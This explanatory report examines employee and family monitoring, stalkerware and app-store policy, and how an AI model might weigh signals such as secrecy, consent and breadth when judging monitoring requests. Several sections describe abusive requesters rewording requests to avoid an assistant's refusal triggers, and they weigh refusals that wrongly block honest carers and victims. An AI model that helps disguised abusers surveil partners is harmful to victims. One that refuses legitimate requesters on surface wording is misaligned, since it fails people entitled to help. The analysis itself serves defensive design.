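| Performance | −0.01 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing or theft | 0.09 |

These effects are small. A correlation of 0.11 means monitoring accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in stress. The two analyses also draw on overlapping research, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Even if the average effect is near zero, monitoring could still help in some workplaces and hurt in others.

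Monitoring does seem to help where the employer has a specific problem and the software detects it. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 American restaurants that adopted software for spotting theft by waiting staff. Revenue rose by about 7 percent, far more than the value of the thefts the software could identify, perhaps because staff who could no longer steal put more effort into selling. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) found the opposite in a Chinese phone factory, where output rose by 10 to 15 percent on production lines he hid behind a curtain. The workers knew faster ways of doing the job but avoided using them in front of managers.

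Safety is a stronger reason to monitor drivers, but monitoring doesn't automatically improve it. The United States began requiring most long-distance lorries to record driving hours electronically in December 2017. *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) found that drivers then broke the limits on hours less often. Accidents didn't measurably fall, and drivers at smaller firms committed more offences such as speeding, apparently to cover the same distance in the time allowed. An employer who tracks hours without changing the delivery schedule could cause the same problem.

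Newer research on stress relies mostly on surveys. In a 2023 American Psychological Association poll, 56 percent of monitored workers said they usually felt tense or stressed at work, compared with 40 percent of unmonitored workers. The difference may arise because stressful workplaces monitor more. *Private Eyes, They See Your Every Move* (Glavin, Bierman and Schieman, 2024) linked surveillance of Canadian workers to greater distress and lower job satisfaction, through heavier pressure, less autonomy and a sense of violated privacy.

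Researchers have paid less attention to trust. Holland, Cooper and Hecker (2015) surveyed 500 Australian employees and found that those under more electronic monitoring trusted management less. The pattern held only for manual workers, so it is most relevant to employers of people such as delivery drivers. Monitoring may have reduced trust, or suspicious managers may have reduced it before the monitoring began.

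### Monitoring one worker

The delivery firm justifies tracking by needs that apply to every driver. Those needs don't explain a manager's request for one named driver's location history.

A manager may have a good reason to monitor workers secretly. In *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), a supermarket was losing up to about €25,000 a month. The manager hid cameras over the checkouts without telling staff and dismissed the employees caught stealing. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation, because the manager had a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct, the cameras covered an area open to the public, and they ran for only ten days. The court warned that the slightest suspicion wouldn't have been enough. The ruling permits a short, narrow investigation of a documented loss, and a manager with a genuine case should be able to describe the loss and involve someone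 from personnel or a lawyer.

A manager who has permission to open the tracking system may still use it for something the company never authorised, such as following a driver who is a former girlfriend or who complained last week about unpaid overtime. A second person should therefore approve any search for one worker's history, and the system should log who looked.

Union activity needs special protection because an employer can defeat an organising drive just by finding out who is behind it. A map showing six drivers at the same café every Thursday could reveal the organisers. The National Labor Relations Act forbids most American private employers to spy on organising or to give workers the impression that they are doing so. In 2022 the general counsel of the labour board that enforces the Act proposed stricter treatment of electronic monitoring, but her successor withdrew the proposal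 in February 2025. The Act doesn't cover independent contractors, and many delivery platforms classify their couriers as contractors.

An employer may legitimately scan outgoing email for stolen customer records, but adding the word "union" to the scan goes beyond looking for stolen data.

### When the employer is also family

Suppose a husband runs a plumbing business and his wife does its accounts. He has a sound reason to manage the laptop that holds the invoices. A useful check is whether he would set up the same controls for a bookkeeper he wasn't married to. He would probably insist on a passcode and backups, but he wouldn't need to know where the bookkeeper was on Saturday.

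A wife who works for her husband is less free to refuse monitoring than an ordinary employee, because she could lose both her income and her home if they argue. Employing her doesn't exempt him from coercive-control law. The best arrangement is to keep the business accounts separate from her personal ones and have the firm's outside IT supplier hold the administrator's password.

A live-in domestic worker has a different problem, because her workplace is also where she sleeps. If the daughter hires a live-in carer for her father, a kitchen camera meant to detect his falls will also film the carer eating breakfast on her day off. The daughter should show her the camera before she accepts the job, agree with her when it will be on, and keep it out of her bedroom and bathroom. Parents who want a camera while a nanny looks after a baby have a serious reason, since a baby can't report mistreatment,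 and they can take the same steps.

Employers can also use monitoring to trap a live-in domestic worker. If a family keeps her passport, tracks her phone and questions her about each trip to the shops, she may be unable to leave. The International Labour Organization's Domestic Workers Convention requires countries that ratify it to protect live-in workers' privacy and their right to keep their own documents and leave the house during time off, but the United States hasn't ratified it. American labour law doesn't protect domestic workers' right to organise either. In Europe, the GDPR exempts purely household activities. A family would struggle to argue that this exemption covers supervising an employee, but she would have to bring her complaint against the people who house her.

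A small business owner can also misuse the firm's device management software on a relative's phone. Apple's *Review and delete configuration profiles*, part of its personal safety advice, covers unexpected management profiles because these tools may allow access to a device's data or location. If a husband puts the same controls on his wife's phone as on a delivery driver's, he can remove apps, change settings or erase everything, but the purposes that justify those controls at work don't apply. This is true even if his firm pays the phone bill, since that doesn't make her an employee.

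Phone makers have built in some protection. A supervised iPhone displays a message at the top of its settings. Apple's Stolen Device Protection also delays manual enrolment in device management by an hour, but only in unfamiliar places, so it doesn't delay someone who enrols the phone at home. If a company added the iPhone to Apple's business programme by hand, its user has 30 days to release it from management, according to *Why does the device have the option to unenroll*, a support page from the management-software company Jamf.

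Apple advises a wife who finds a management profile she doesn't recognise to consider her safety before deleting it. When a phone leaves management, it tries to notify the management service, so her husband could find out within minutes. If she is afraid of him, she should talk to a domestic-abuse advocate before changing the profile, and call from a phone he doesn't manage.

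## What each signal reveals about a monitoring request

A husband who wants employer-style controls on his wife's phone can tell an assistant that she is an employee, or his mother with dementia. The assistant has to judge the request from signals, which are observable features that indicate abuse is more or less likely.

A feature is useful as a signal only if it appears more often in one group than in the other. In *Surveillance Disguised as Protection*, sideloaded and Play Store apps were about equally likely to use a permission that makes an app harder to delete, so a parent can infer almost nothing about where an app came from if it has that permission. She can infer much more from a disguised name, because only sideloaded apps had one.

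### The same information in different hands

Helen Nissenbaum, who studies information ethics at Cornell Tech, developed a theory that helps explain which features of a request ought to matter. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she proposed judging each flow of information by the norms of the setting where it takes place. On this view, information can be shared and still be private if it goes to the right people on the right terms.

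Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, lists five things to specify before judging a flow of information: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the terms on which it passes. These terms, which she calls "transmission principles", include consent, notice, confidentiality, reciprocity and coercion. People are identified by role, such as nurse or employer, so the same person can be a proper recipient in one role and an improper one in another.

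Suppose a woman is in hospital after a seizure, and a sensor in her bed alerts the night nurse whenever she gets up. Her husband later wants the same sensor at home, with the alerts sent to him. The nurse receives the alerts to treat her, must keep them confidential, answers to the hospital for how she uses them, and stops receiving them when the woman goes home. The husband has none of these duties, and his alerts have no end date. If his wife asks him to watch for seizures at night, it becomes proper for him to receive the alerts too. It would be improper for the nurse to use the sensor to find out whether a patient she was dating had a visitor.

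Nissenbaum argues that leaving out any of the theory's five parameters makes a description ambiguous, and cites two large studies in which people judged short descriptions of information practices. "Help me share my wife's location with me" specifies the subject, recipient and type of information, but not the terms on which the information would be shared. An assistant can use the theory to notice what is missing and ask about it.

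The five parameters also leave out what the recipient does with the information. Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who worked with Nissenbaum, has urged her to add use as a sixth parameter, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. Coercive control is a good reason to add it. Two husbands could receive their wives' locations on the same terms, but one checks the map to decide when to start dinner and the other checks it to catch his wife lying.

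The main objection to the theory is that a setting's norms may be unjust. Nissenbaum starts by favouring established norms because she thinks they usually represent a settled compromise between different interests. McDonald and Forte (2020), in *The Politics of Privacy Theories*, reply that the most privileged members of a group often set its norms, so the needs of vulnerable people, including survivors of partner violence and surveillance, can be overlooked. In a community where men routinely read their wives' messages, a husband could claim that he was only following the norm. Elsewhere, he could still appeal to openness between spouses. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), says that "reciprocal transparency" is often a strong norm within marriage.

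Nissenbaum answers that an established norm gets only a presumption in its favour, and that we must then consider the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting itself. She admits that critics may find her trust in established norms naive, but hopes this evaluation will expose norms that merely serve the powerful. It would do so in the husband's case, because his wife has an interest in seeing her friends without being interrogated, her freedom matters whatever the neighbours do, and a marriage in which she is afraid to go out serves no purpose she would recognise.

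The reply works for a case as clear as that one, but applying the theory takes a lot of judgment. Diamantis argues that the theory's values are so open-ended, and social settings so easy to describe in competing ways, that both sides of a dispute can usually justify themselves. He is writing about lawsuits between individuals and corporations, where he expects the richer side to benefit. The problem is more lopsided for an assistant, because it hears only the requester's description of the marriage.

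Some settings have no agreed norm. For example, the people Doerfler's team surveyed were divided over ongoing location sharing between partners. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) accepts that when no norm governs a flow of information, there may be no definite answer about whether it is appropriate. An assistant can't just rely on the law instead, because laws don't always match the norms people live by, as *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) points out. The theory is therefore more useful for helping an assistant choose what to ask than for helping it decide.

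### Consent and notice

Consent distinguishes care from control when the monitored person gave it herself, understood what she was agreeing to, and could have refused without being punished. It is misleading when she agreed out of fear, or when she agreed to share her location for one trip and her husband treats that as permission to monitor everything. A lack of consent doesn't prove abuse either, because someone without the capacity to decide may be unable to consent.

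An assistant normally sees only the requester's claim that the person to be monitored agreed, which takes a few seconds to type. An AI agent might get better evidence of consent by sending that person a sharing invitation and waiting for them to accept it. But a husband who has his wife's phone and passcode can accept it for her.

Under Google's policy, a spouse's consent does not make a surveillance app acceptable. *Security & Privacy Product Inclusion*, a paper by Google staff (Kleidermacher, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024), explains that Google accepts surveillance apps only for parents or for organisations managing devices, and that these apps may not track a spouse "even with their knowledge and permission". Couples can still share their locations through Google Maps, so the policy is less harsh than it would be if it covered every kind of location sharing.

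Notice is a weaker condition than consent, because a person can know about monitoring that she never agreed to. Notice helps rule out arrangements that work only if she doesn't know, such as recording her conversations to catch her out, but otherwise it can be badly misleading. Kleidermacher and colleagues report, from their own research and interviews with domestic-abuse support groups, that people targeted with stalkerware often know it is there and are afraid to remove it. Abusers often tell them about it as part of the abuse. A father with dementia, by contrast, may have the pendant explained to him every morning and still sincerely say that nobody told him.

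An agent with access to the phone can check whether it displays a monitoring icon or a reminder went out, but not who read the reminder. For example, a husband could have dismissed it while his wife was in the shower, or it could have gone to an email account he controls.

### Claims of relationship, authority and ownership

A requester's relationship to the monitored person matters because a parent has authority over a child that a husband lacks over his wife. An assistant usually can't verify the relationship, and neither can many monitoring products. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* reports that when sideloaded apps had any safeguards against misuse, those safeguards relied on unverified information from the user.

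Even a real relationship may not justify the request. *The VACCINE Framework for Building DLP Systems* (2017), a paper on software that prevents data leaks, gives the example of a parent who asks a school for a student's grades. Under the American privacy rule the paper quotes, the school must refuse unless the student has given express written authorisation, even if it has confirmed that the requester is the student's parent.

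Claims that count against the requester are more believable than claims that help him. A man gains nothing by falsely saying that the phone he wants to monitor belongs to his ex-wife, so an assistant can usually believe him. If he says it belongs to his eight-year-old son, he may be telling the truth, or he may have realised that this answer gets more help.

Documents can support a claim of formal authority, but an assistant can only partly verify them. A husband who claims to be his wife's guardian could send a forged court order, or a real one that covers only her finances. From a photograph of the order, an assistant can check whether the names, dates and powers match the request. This would expose a careless lie, or an honest mistake by a daughter who has misunderstood her powers. But the assistant can't tell from a photograph whether the order is genuine and current, or who is typing.

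Checking a document with the body that issued it would be more reliable. For many lasting powers of attorney in England and Wales, for example, the attorney can give an organisation a code to view the document online. An assistant with access to that service could detect an invented document, but would still need to establish who was using the code. An agent working inside a company's device-management system has good evidence that the company controls the enrolled phones, but not that every phone belongs to an employee, since the owner of a small firm can enrol his wife's phone.

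A missing document is poor evidence of abuse, since most honest carers have no court order. A determined abuser has more reason than an honest carer to produce a convincing document, and even a real court order can belong to an abusive guardian.

Device ownership is useful mainly when an organisation issued the phone for work. Within a family, it often shows only who paid. Some phones also have more than one user. Kleidermacher and colleagues describe a survey of 2,000 consumers in each of several countries. Among smartphone users, 8 percent in Japan, 9 percent in Germany, 40 percent in Kenya and 73 percent in India shared a phone with someone in their household. An assistant that treats access to another person's phone as suspicious would therefore raise many more false alarms in India than in Japan. If it treats access as permission to monitor, it would expose Indian women who share a phone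 with their husbands but still want some privacy from them.

An agent can sometimes see whose account is on a device. This can be misleading, because a requester can set up a phone in his own name before giving it to the person he wants to monitor.

### Purpose, breadth and duration

A respectable stated purpose proves little because it is easy to invent. It becomes more useful when an assistant compares it with the data the requester wants. If a daughter fears that her father will go out at night, a door alert fits that purpose, but access to his emails doesn't. A requester who gives an incriminating purpose, such as catching his wife cheating, is probably telling the truth.

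The breadth of a request is one of the better signals because an assistant can see it directly. A requester who wants access to someone's messages, location and microphone eventually has to ask for it. If the requester asks for more than the danger they describe could justify, the assistant can notice this without knowing whether their story is true.

Broad requests still produce false alarms, because worried people ask for everything when they don't know what will help. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* cites research showing that software developers also add unnecessary permissions, because the documentation is poor and a missing permission can crash an app. In the paper's own sample, the Play Store app MobileFence requested 19 permissions that Android classes as dangerous, while the sideloaded apps Bark and Kidlogger requested 14 and 12. Sorting these three apps by permissions alone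 would put them in the wrong groups.

A narrow request can also be dangerous. A man looking for a former partner who has fled may need her location only once, and access to a single recovery email account can let him into all her other accounts.

Duration has the same weakness. A mother who wants to follow her daughter's location during a school trip can give an end date, which makes her request more credible. But a man with dementia will probably need help for the rest of his life, so his daughter can't honestly give one. An abuser can also agree to an end date and then renew the monitoring when it arrives, which an agent may be unable to predict from the original request. An end date is more useful as a limit on the monitoring, if the software enforces it, than as evidence of the requester's motives.

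### Refusal and secrecy

For monitoring between capable adults, the best single test is probably whether the monitored person can object or leave. A wife who can switch off location sharing without facing complaints has real control over the arrangement. An AI agent may find the off switch, but it can't see what happens at home after she uses it.

The test works less well for people who can't safely manage alone. A mother has good reason to stop a seven-year-old from deleting a content filter. The app Kidlogger doesn't disguise its name, but it makes itself hard to remove by minimising the settings window whenever someone tries to open its uninstall page.

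The husband can claim that his wife is free to switch the sharing off, but if he also asks how to stop her, that request is much better evidence than his claim. The assistant could also ask what he would do if she switched it off. He can prepare an answer to that too, but an honest requester may realise that he has never thought about it.

A request for secrecy is the most obvious warning sign. Someone protecting a capable adult rarely has a good reason to hide the monitoring from that person. In other cases, secrecy may be justified, such as when an employer is investigating a documented theft or a parent fears that a groomer will tell a child to move to another app. A carer may also ask for a discreet tracker because a conspicuous one frightens her father.

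A victim may also use the word "secretly." For example, a woman may ask how to share her location with her sister without her husband noticing. She is the one being monitored, she has agreed to it, and she is hiding it from someone who might hurt her. An assistant that looked for secretive wording without asking who was hiding what from whom would refuse her, but it would not refuse an abuser who monitors his wife openly.

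| Signal | Helps when | Misleads when | What an assistant can see | How easily a requester can fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | She could refuse without punishment | She is afraid, or lacks capacity | A claim, or sometimes an accepted invitation | Very easily |
| Notice | The monitoring works only if she doesn't know | An abuser announces it, or a man with dementia forgets it | Icons and reminders, if an agent has access | Easily, with her phone in hand |
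| Claimed relationship | He admits to a role that gives no authority | The claim is true but doesn't justify the request | Usually only the claim | Very easily |
| Formal authority | The issuing body confirms it | The holder abuses it, or an honest carer has no papers | A document, but rarely its validity | Easily in a photograph, less easily against a register |
| Device ownership | An organisation issued the phone for work | The phone was a gift, or the household shares it | Sometimes the account or enrolment | Easily |
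| Stated purpose | It doesn't fit the data, or is incriminating | An abuser gives a respectable reason | The claim and how well it fits the request | Very easily |
| Breadth of data | The request goes far beyond the danger | A worried carer asks for too much, or an abuser needs one setting | The data requested | Less easily, because he must ask for what he wants |
| Duration | An end date matches a particular event | The need is permanent, or one look is enough to do harm | The chosen end date, but not later renewals | Easily |
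| Ability to object or leave | He wants to stop a capable adult from switching it off | The person can't safely manage without it | The off switch, but not the consequences of using it | Easily |
| Request for secrecy | He wants to hide it from a capable adult | A victim is hiding her own plans, or an abuser monitors openly | His wording and the settings he asks for | Easily, by not mentioning it |

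### From a signal to a probability

Even a good signal can flag mostly innocent people when abuse is uncommon among requests. To see how much a signal should change an assistant's estimate, it helps to work in odds, meaning the number of abusive requests for each legitimate one. The rule is:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds that a request is abusive before the assistant considers the signal, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the signal appears in abusive requests as in legitimate ones.

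Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 monitoring requests are abusive, and that the requester asks for secrecy in 60 percent of the abusive ones and 10 percent of the legitimate ones.

| | Abusive | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for secrecy | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Doesn't ask for secrecy | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The prior odds are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 10, which is 6, so the posterior odds are 6 to 19. That means 30 of the 125 flagged requests are abusive, or 24 percent, compared with 5 percent of all requests. About three-quarters of the people flagged have done nothing wrong, and the signal misses 20 of the 50 abusive requests. Whether 24 percent is enough to justify a refusal depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

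How often this signal correctly identifies abuse depends heavily on how common abusive requests are. If 5 requests in 1,000 were abusive, the signal would be right about 3 percent of the time. If 500 were, it would be right about 86 percent of the time. An assistant on a dementia charity's website should therefore draw a different conclusion from the same sentence than an assistant on a forum about cheating spouses.

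Malware detectors can score much higher in tests with an unrealistically large share of malicious apps. Kleidermacher and colleagues reproduce results from a 2019 study by Pendlebury and co-authors, which scored detectors from 0 to 1 by combining the share of malicious apps they caught with how often their alarms were correct. One detector scored 0.96 when 90 percent of the test apps were malicious. With the same mix of training data, it scored 0.30 when 10 percent were malicious, the share Pendlebury and co-authors treated as realistic. A developer who tests an assistant mostly on abusive requests could likewise greatly overestimate how well it will work.

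Surveys of abuse don't measure the missing prior, which is the share of monitoring requests that are abusive. Kleidermacher and colleagues cite a US government survey from 2016 and 2017, in which 13.5 percent of women and 5.2 percent of men had been stalked by an intimate partner. The number of people stalked doesn't determine the number of abusive requests, because many stalkers never ask an assistant for help, while one persistent stalker could send it a hundred requests.

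Real likelihood ratios are also hard to obtain, but data on apps allow a rough calculation. Among the 20 sideloaded apps in *Surveillance Disguised as Protection*, all eight that the detection tool TinyCheck classed as stalkerware disguised their names, but so did nine of the other 12. A disguise was therefore 1.33 times as common among the apps that TinyCheck flagged. This is a weak signal, partly because all 20 apps came from outside the app store, where disguises are normal. A different list of stalkerware would give a different ratio. The ratio also describes only apps, so it can't show how often abusive and legitimate requesters ask an assistant for secrecy.

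Neither Tseng's study of forums nor Freed's study of survivors had a comparison group of legitimate requests, so neither can show how often an honest mother or carer uses the same words as an abuser. Estimating this would require a sample of real requests and reliable information about what happened to the people monitored. AI developers have the requests but usually don't learn the outcomes, many of which are known to support centres that don't have the requests. Until someone links the requests to the outcomes without endangering victims, any likelihood ratio a developer gives secrecy, such as 6, is a guess.

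### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the husband asks for secrecy and also wants to read all his wife's messages. In the same invented example, 60 percent of abusive requesters and 15 percent of legitimate ones want all the messages, a likelihood ratio of 4. If the two signals are independent within each group, multiplying the posterior odds of 6 to 19 by 4 gives 24 to 19, or a 56 percent chance of abuse.

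That calculation is valid only if, within each group, people who ask for secrecy are no more likely than others to want the messages. They probably are more likely, because vendors often sell hidden apps and message reading together. A frightened parent who has seen an advertisement for one of these apps may ask for everything in it. Suppose that 27 of the 30 abusive requesters who want secrecy also want the messages, as do 76 of the 95 legitimate ones. Then 27 of the 103 people who ask for both, or 26 percent, are abusive. The second signal barely changes the estimate, whereas multiplying the ratios would have more than doubled it.

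Reassuring signals can overlap even more. A requester may say that his mother has dementia, that he has power of attorney, that she agreed and that he wants to keep her safe. All four claims come from him, so they are not independent evidence. If he is lying about the first, he will probably lie about the others. A message from his mother's doctor would add more than a fifth claim from him, if the doctor really sent it.

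### When requesters learn the right words

A signal's likelihood ratio also changes as people react to how the signal is used. Suppose abusive requesters discover that an assistant refuses anyone who mentions secrecy, and the share who mention it falls from 60 percent to 10 percent, the same as among legitimate requesters. Out of 1,000 requests, the assistant now refuses only 5 of the 50 abusive ones and still refuses 95 legitimate ones, so a refused request is no more likely to be abusive than any other.

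If the share of abusers who ask for secrecy fell below 10 percent, a request for secrecy would become weak evidence of innocence. This could happen because abusers, unlike honest people, have a reason to find out which words cause a refusal. A father who has never thought about stalkerware may ask for a "hidden" app so that his young son won't delete it.

In 2014 the US Department of Justice brought criminal charges against the makers of StealthGenie, a spyware app. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* cites research suggesting that the case led some vendors of monitoring software to stop advertising to people with "cheating partners" and to promote the monitoring of children and employees instead. A requester can make the same change by rewording one sentence. If an assistant tells him exactly which phrase made it refuse, he may learn to change that phrase and try again in a new conversation.

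Signals stay useful longer when an abuser can't drop them without giving up something he wants. A husband can stop writing "secretly", but if he wants a tracker that his wife can't see, he still has to reject the visible one. If he wants her messages, he has to ask for them or get them some other way. The settings he insists on are therefore better evidence than the reasons he gives. But they won't identify a husband who is satisfied with visible location sharing and plans to question his wife about it every evening.

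## How app stores, phone makers and regulators separate monitoring apps from stalkerware

App store reviewers can't tell whether the person using an app will be a worried father or a jealous husband, but they can check what the app does and how its developer advertises it. Google therefore requires monitoring apps to stay visible on the monitored phone and keep a recognisable icon, and it bars developers from promoting them as a way to spy. A husband who lies about his reasons gets the same visible app as the father. Phone makers have taken a similar approach to Bluetooth trackers, and American regulators have included it in orders against sellers of monitoring apps.

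### What the stores allow

Google announced an explicit ban on stalkerware in September 2020. According to SiliconANGLE (2020), the ban covered code that sends personal information off a phone without adequate notice or consent and without a persistent notification. Google made exceptions for parental monitoring and for organisations managing devices, but didn't specify how the notification should work with children.

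The 2020 wording also left a loophole for tracking spouses. Privacy International's *Stalkerware won't disappear with a notification* quotes a sentence that prohibited tracking a spouse without her knowledge or permission "unless a persistent notification is displayed". Read literally, that let a husband track his wife without her permission as long as her phone displayed the notification. Google's current ban on spouse-tracking apps closes this loophole.

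Under Google's *Use of the isMonitoringTool Flag*, only the exceptions for parents and employers remain. Kleidermacher and colleagues list further conditions:

- The app must show a persistent notification whenever it runs, and an icon that clearly identifies it.
- It must not hide its tracking or mislead users about it.
- The developer must not present it as a tool for secret surveillance.
- Neither the app nor its store page may link to a version elsewhere that breaks the rules.

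Developers must also declare in the app's program files that it is a monitoring tool. In 2024 Google gave them three labels to choose from: child monitoring, enterprise management and "other", which Google's reviewers assess. None of the labels is for carers, so the developer of an app for monitoring adults with dementia, such as the daughter's father, can't be sure that Google will accept it. The daughter can still use ordinary location sharing, or a pendant that doesn't depend on her father's phone.

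Privacy International objects that the permitted apps are technically no different from stalkerware, since both exist to give someone extended access to another person's phone. Both do give the person monitoring the same information, but the permitted apps show a persistent notification, which is a technical difference that reviewers can test for.

Apple's review guidelines require an app to obtain explicit consent and give a clear visual or audible signal when it records a user's activity. Apple also restricts device management to organisations and, in limited cases, parental-control companies. The iPhone's design probably matters more than either rule, because an app normally can't read another app's data. *Comparing User Perceptions of Anti-Stalkerware Apps with the Technical Reality* (Fassl, Anell and colleagues, 2022) notes that most commercial stalkerware for iPhones relies on the monitored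 person's iCloud account instead. An iPhone owner therefore needs to protect her iCloud password and recovery details at least as carefully as the phone. Since 2022 Apple has offered Safety Check, which shows her which people and apps have access to her information and lets her cut them off, though an abuser may notice when she does.

### How developers responded

In *Catch Me If You Scan*, Vijay, Saavedra and Hutchings examined 82 app versions released between 2012 and 2025 from four stalkerware families, each a group of related products from one developer. They read the code, ran apps on two test phones, and compared the changes between versions with the dates of new rules from Google.

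Developers who sold only through their own websites ignored the Play Store's rules. Those who wanted to stay in the store complied slowly. One developer's app kept its access to call logs and text messages until December 2019, 11 months after Google's deadline, and added the monitoring-tool declaration in June 2023, almost three years late. Others in the store never added it. Some notifications met the technical requirement, but the phone's owner would have learned nothing from them because the icon was invisible or the title sounded like part of Android.

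Play Store rules made the monitoring apps sold there less capable. The store versions requested fewer permissions than the versions on developers' own sites and generally couldn't access calls and texts. One product's website version let the person monitoring the phone take photographs remotely, while its store version took a photograph only after someone failed to unlock the phone.

Vijay and colleagues conclude that Google's policies mainly displace abusive functions rather than eliminate them. Their evidence supports this for the four families, which they chose partly because each illustrated a different strategy. It doesn't show how many customers still get a product after it leaves the store. Some probably don't, since the study of infidelity forums found that monitoring sometimes declined when a person lacked the technical ability to continue. Making an app harder to get could therefore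 prevent some abuse even if the app remains available.

### Whether Android's defences worked

Android's built-in protections also apply to apps from outside the store. *Thwart Me If You Can* draws on 8,428 samples of Android stalkerware that the Coalition Against Stalkerware collected up to December 2022. The researchers converted 8,421 of these back into readable code. Many were versions of the same product, and the set contained 3,143 distinct app identifiers.

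The researchers searched each sample for the permissions and system functions needed for nine capabilities. About 91 percent could track location, 70 percent could read text messages and 54 percent could read call logs. To check the results, they used a separate program to trace how data moved through 50 apps, and they installed the apps written for Android 9 or later on simulated phones.

They then compared samples written for different versions of Android. If a protection added in a new version had blocked a capability, apps written for that version should have lacked that capability. None of the capabilities disappeared from the apps written for recent versions.

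| Android version | Protection | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Apps in the background receive location updates only a few times an hour | Less frequent tracking |
| 9 | Reading call logs needs its own permission | Anyone holding the unlocked phone can grant it |
| 10 | The user can limit an app's location access to when it is open | The person installing the app can choose permanent access |
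| 11 | A narrower permission covers phone numbers | 136 of 335 samples written for Android 11 or later still logged calls |
| 12 | An icon appears when an app uses the camera or microphone | The recording continues unless someone notices and stops it |

The paper describes the Android 8 change as effective against real-time tracking, but bases this on Android's documentation and didn't measure how often installed apps reported a position. Even if the change works, it may not help much against a controlling partner, because a husband who wants to know where his wife spent the afternoon needs only a few positions.

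Android 11 also began withdrawing permissions from apps that the user hadn't opened for several months. Kleidermacher and colleagues, who work for Google, say this makes stalkerware useless even if it runs permanently in the background. *Thwart Me If You Can* doesn't report any test of this in which apps were left installed for months. The two papers also disagree about an older kind of administrator status that makes an app harder to remove. Kleidermacher and colleagues say Android 9 stopped stalkerware from gaining this status, but *Thwart Me If You Can* reports that 2,674 samples still asked for it and that phones could grant it as late as Android 14.

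The study's conclusion that stalkerware adapted with little loss of function is convincing for older phones but less certain for new ones. Only 335 samples, or 4 percent, were written for Android 11 or later, and eight for Android 13. Code that remains in an app may also fail when run. The researchers finished the study before Android 14 introduced stricter controls on apps from outside the store, and they expect those controls to have a significant effect.

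The main weakness is that Android treats whoever is holding the unlocked phone as its owner. A thief in another country has to trick a woman into granting permissions, but her husband can grant them himself while she is asleep and dismiss any warning. Researchers found no surveillance functions in 765 of the app samples they examined, only instructions for the person installing a different app.

Google also can't block every method stalkerware uses without harming other users. Accessibility services read the screen aloud or press buttons for disabled people, and stalkerware uses the same services to read messages. In the international survey that Kleidermacher and colleagues describe, 78 percent of smartphone users in Kenya and 7 percent in Germany used accessibility features. Those features included larger text, which poses no such risk, so the figures overstate how many people a restriction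 on screen reading would affect. The restriction would still harm blind users far more than stalkers, who could look for another method.

### What scanners find and what users believe

Antivirus products often disagree about stalkerware. *Thwart Me If You Can* reports that, on average, 29 percent of the scanners on VirusTotal, a service that checks a file with dozens of scanners, flagged a sample. Vijay and colleagues found that, on average, 32 of 66 scanners flagged versions of the most widely detected family, two flagged a family sold only in the Play Store, and none flagged the current store version of an anti-theft app.

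The low scores may be correct. An anti-theft app that has lost its most invasive functions may deserve a clean result, even if a husband has put it on his wife's phone. A scanner that identifies an app can't determine who agreed to its installation.

Fassl and colleagues studied whether users understand such limits. They analysed more than 500 reviews of two Android apps, Lookout Mobile Security and Anti Spy Mobile PRO, then installed three spyware products on a test phone and examined how the two apps searched for them.

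Lookout identified all three as surveillance software. Anti Spy Mobile identified one and marked the other two as "suspicious", a label it also gave the private messenger Signal. Anti Spy Mobile relied mainly on a built-in list of 494 app identifiers, which its developer had rarely updated since 2018. Lookout classified the family locator Find My Kids as safe, while Anti Spy Mobile labelled it known spyware.

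Some reviewers trusted a scanner because it had caught adware, or because they had used it for years without trouble. One felt "alot more safe" because a scan had found nothing. But someone who can't recognise stalkerware can't tell when a scanner has missed it, so years without an alarm are poor evidence that the scanner works. Some users liked Lookout's regular message that "everything is OK", though an app can display that message whether or not it can detect anything.

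The researchers downloaded both apps in June 2020, so the results are weak evidence about today's versions, and two apps can't represent the whole market. Users still have the same difficulty judging a scanner. Fassl and colleagues consider independent test laboratories the safest guide, if the tests cover partner abuse. iPhone owners have less choice, because Apple doesn't allow apps that claim to scan the phone for viruses.

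### When removing the app is dangerous

Most people who find malware should delete it, but a woman who deletes a monitoring app or management profile that her husband installed may reveal to him that she has found it. Kleidermacher and colleagues therefore treat stalkerware as an exceptional kind of malware, and warn that trying to remove it can lead to physical harm or even death.

Google's paper recommends telling the victim about the surveillance and suggesting what to do next, without necessarily uninstalling the app. It advises her to seek help from a friend, a support group or the police without using the phone. Yet the paper also explains that Google Play Protect, Android's built-in scanner, warns users about stalkerware and disables the stalkerware, which could alert the abuser just as deleting it would. The paper acknowledges this danger but doesn't say how Play Protect avoids it.

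Fassl and colleagues studied two apps that detect spyware, and neither gave users good guidance on how to respond. Lookout highlighted its uninstall button without discussing the alternatives, and Anti Spy Mobile offered the same choices for known spyware as for an ordinary messenger. The researchers suggest fitting the response to the user's situation, since a woman who has moved out can often act sooner than one who still lives with the abuser.

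A warning about monitoring must also reach the victim without alerting the abuser. Kleidermacher and colleagues propose showing it on a smartwatch or computer, or as a banner in Gmail, where another app on the phone couldn't suppress it. Google Maps already sends a monthly email to everyone involved in location sharing. These methods would help a woman whose husband controls only her phone, but some abusers may also read the victim's email.

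### Alerts for trackers

A Bluetooth tracker in a handbag needs no app on the victim's phone, so app stores' rules for monitoring apps can't protect her. Apple designed iPhones to warn users when someone else's AirTag is travelling with them, and AirTags to make a sound after a long separation from their owners. Apple and Google later agreed on a common standard, and since May 2024 iPhones and most Android phones have been able to warn about compatible trackers, whichever company's network they use.

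iPhones and Android phones give the same warning about a tracker regardless of why it is there. A bicycle thief is therefore warned just as a stalking victim would be, which is a problem for the bicycle's owner. Apple and Google have accepted this drawback, which seems right when the alternative is a cheap device that lets someone track people in secret.

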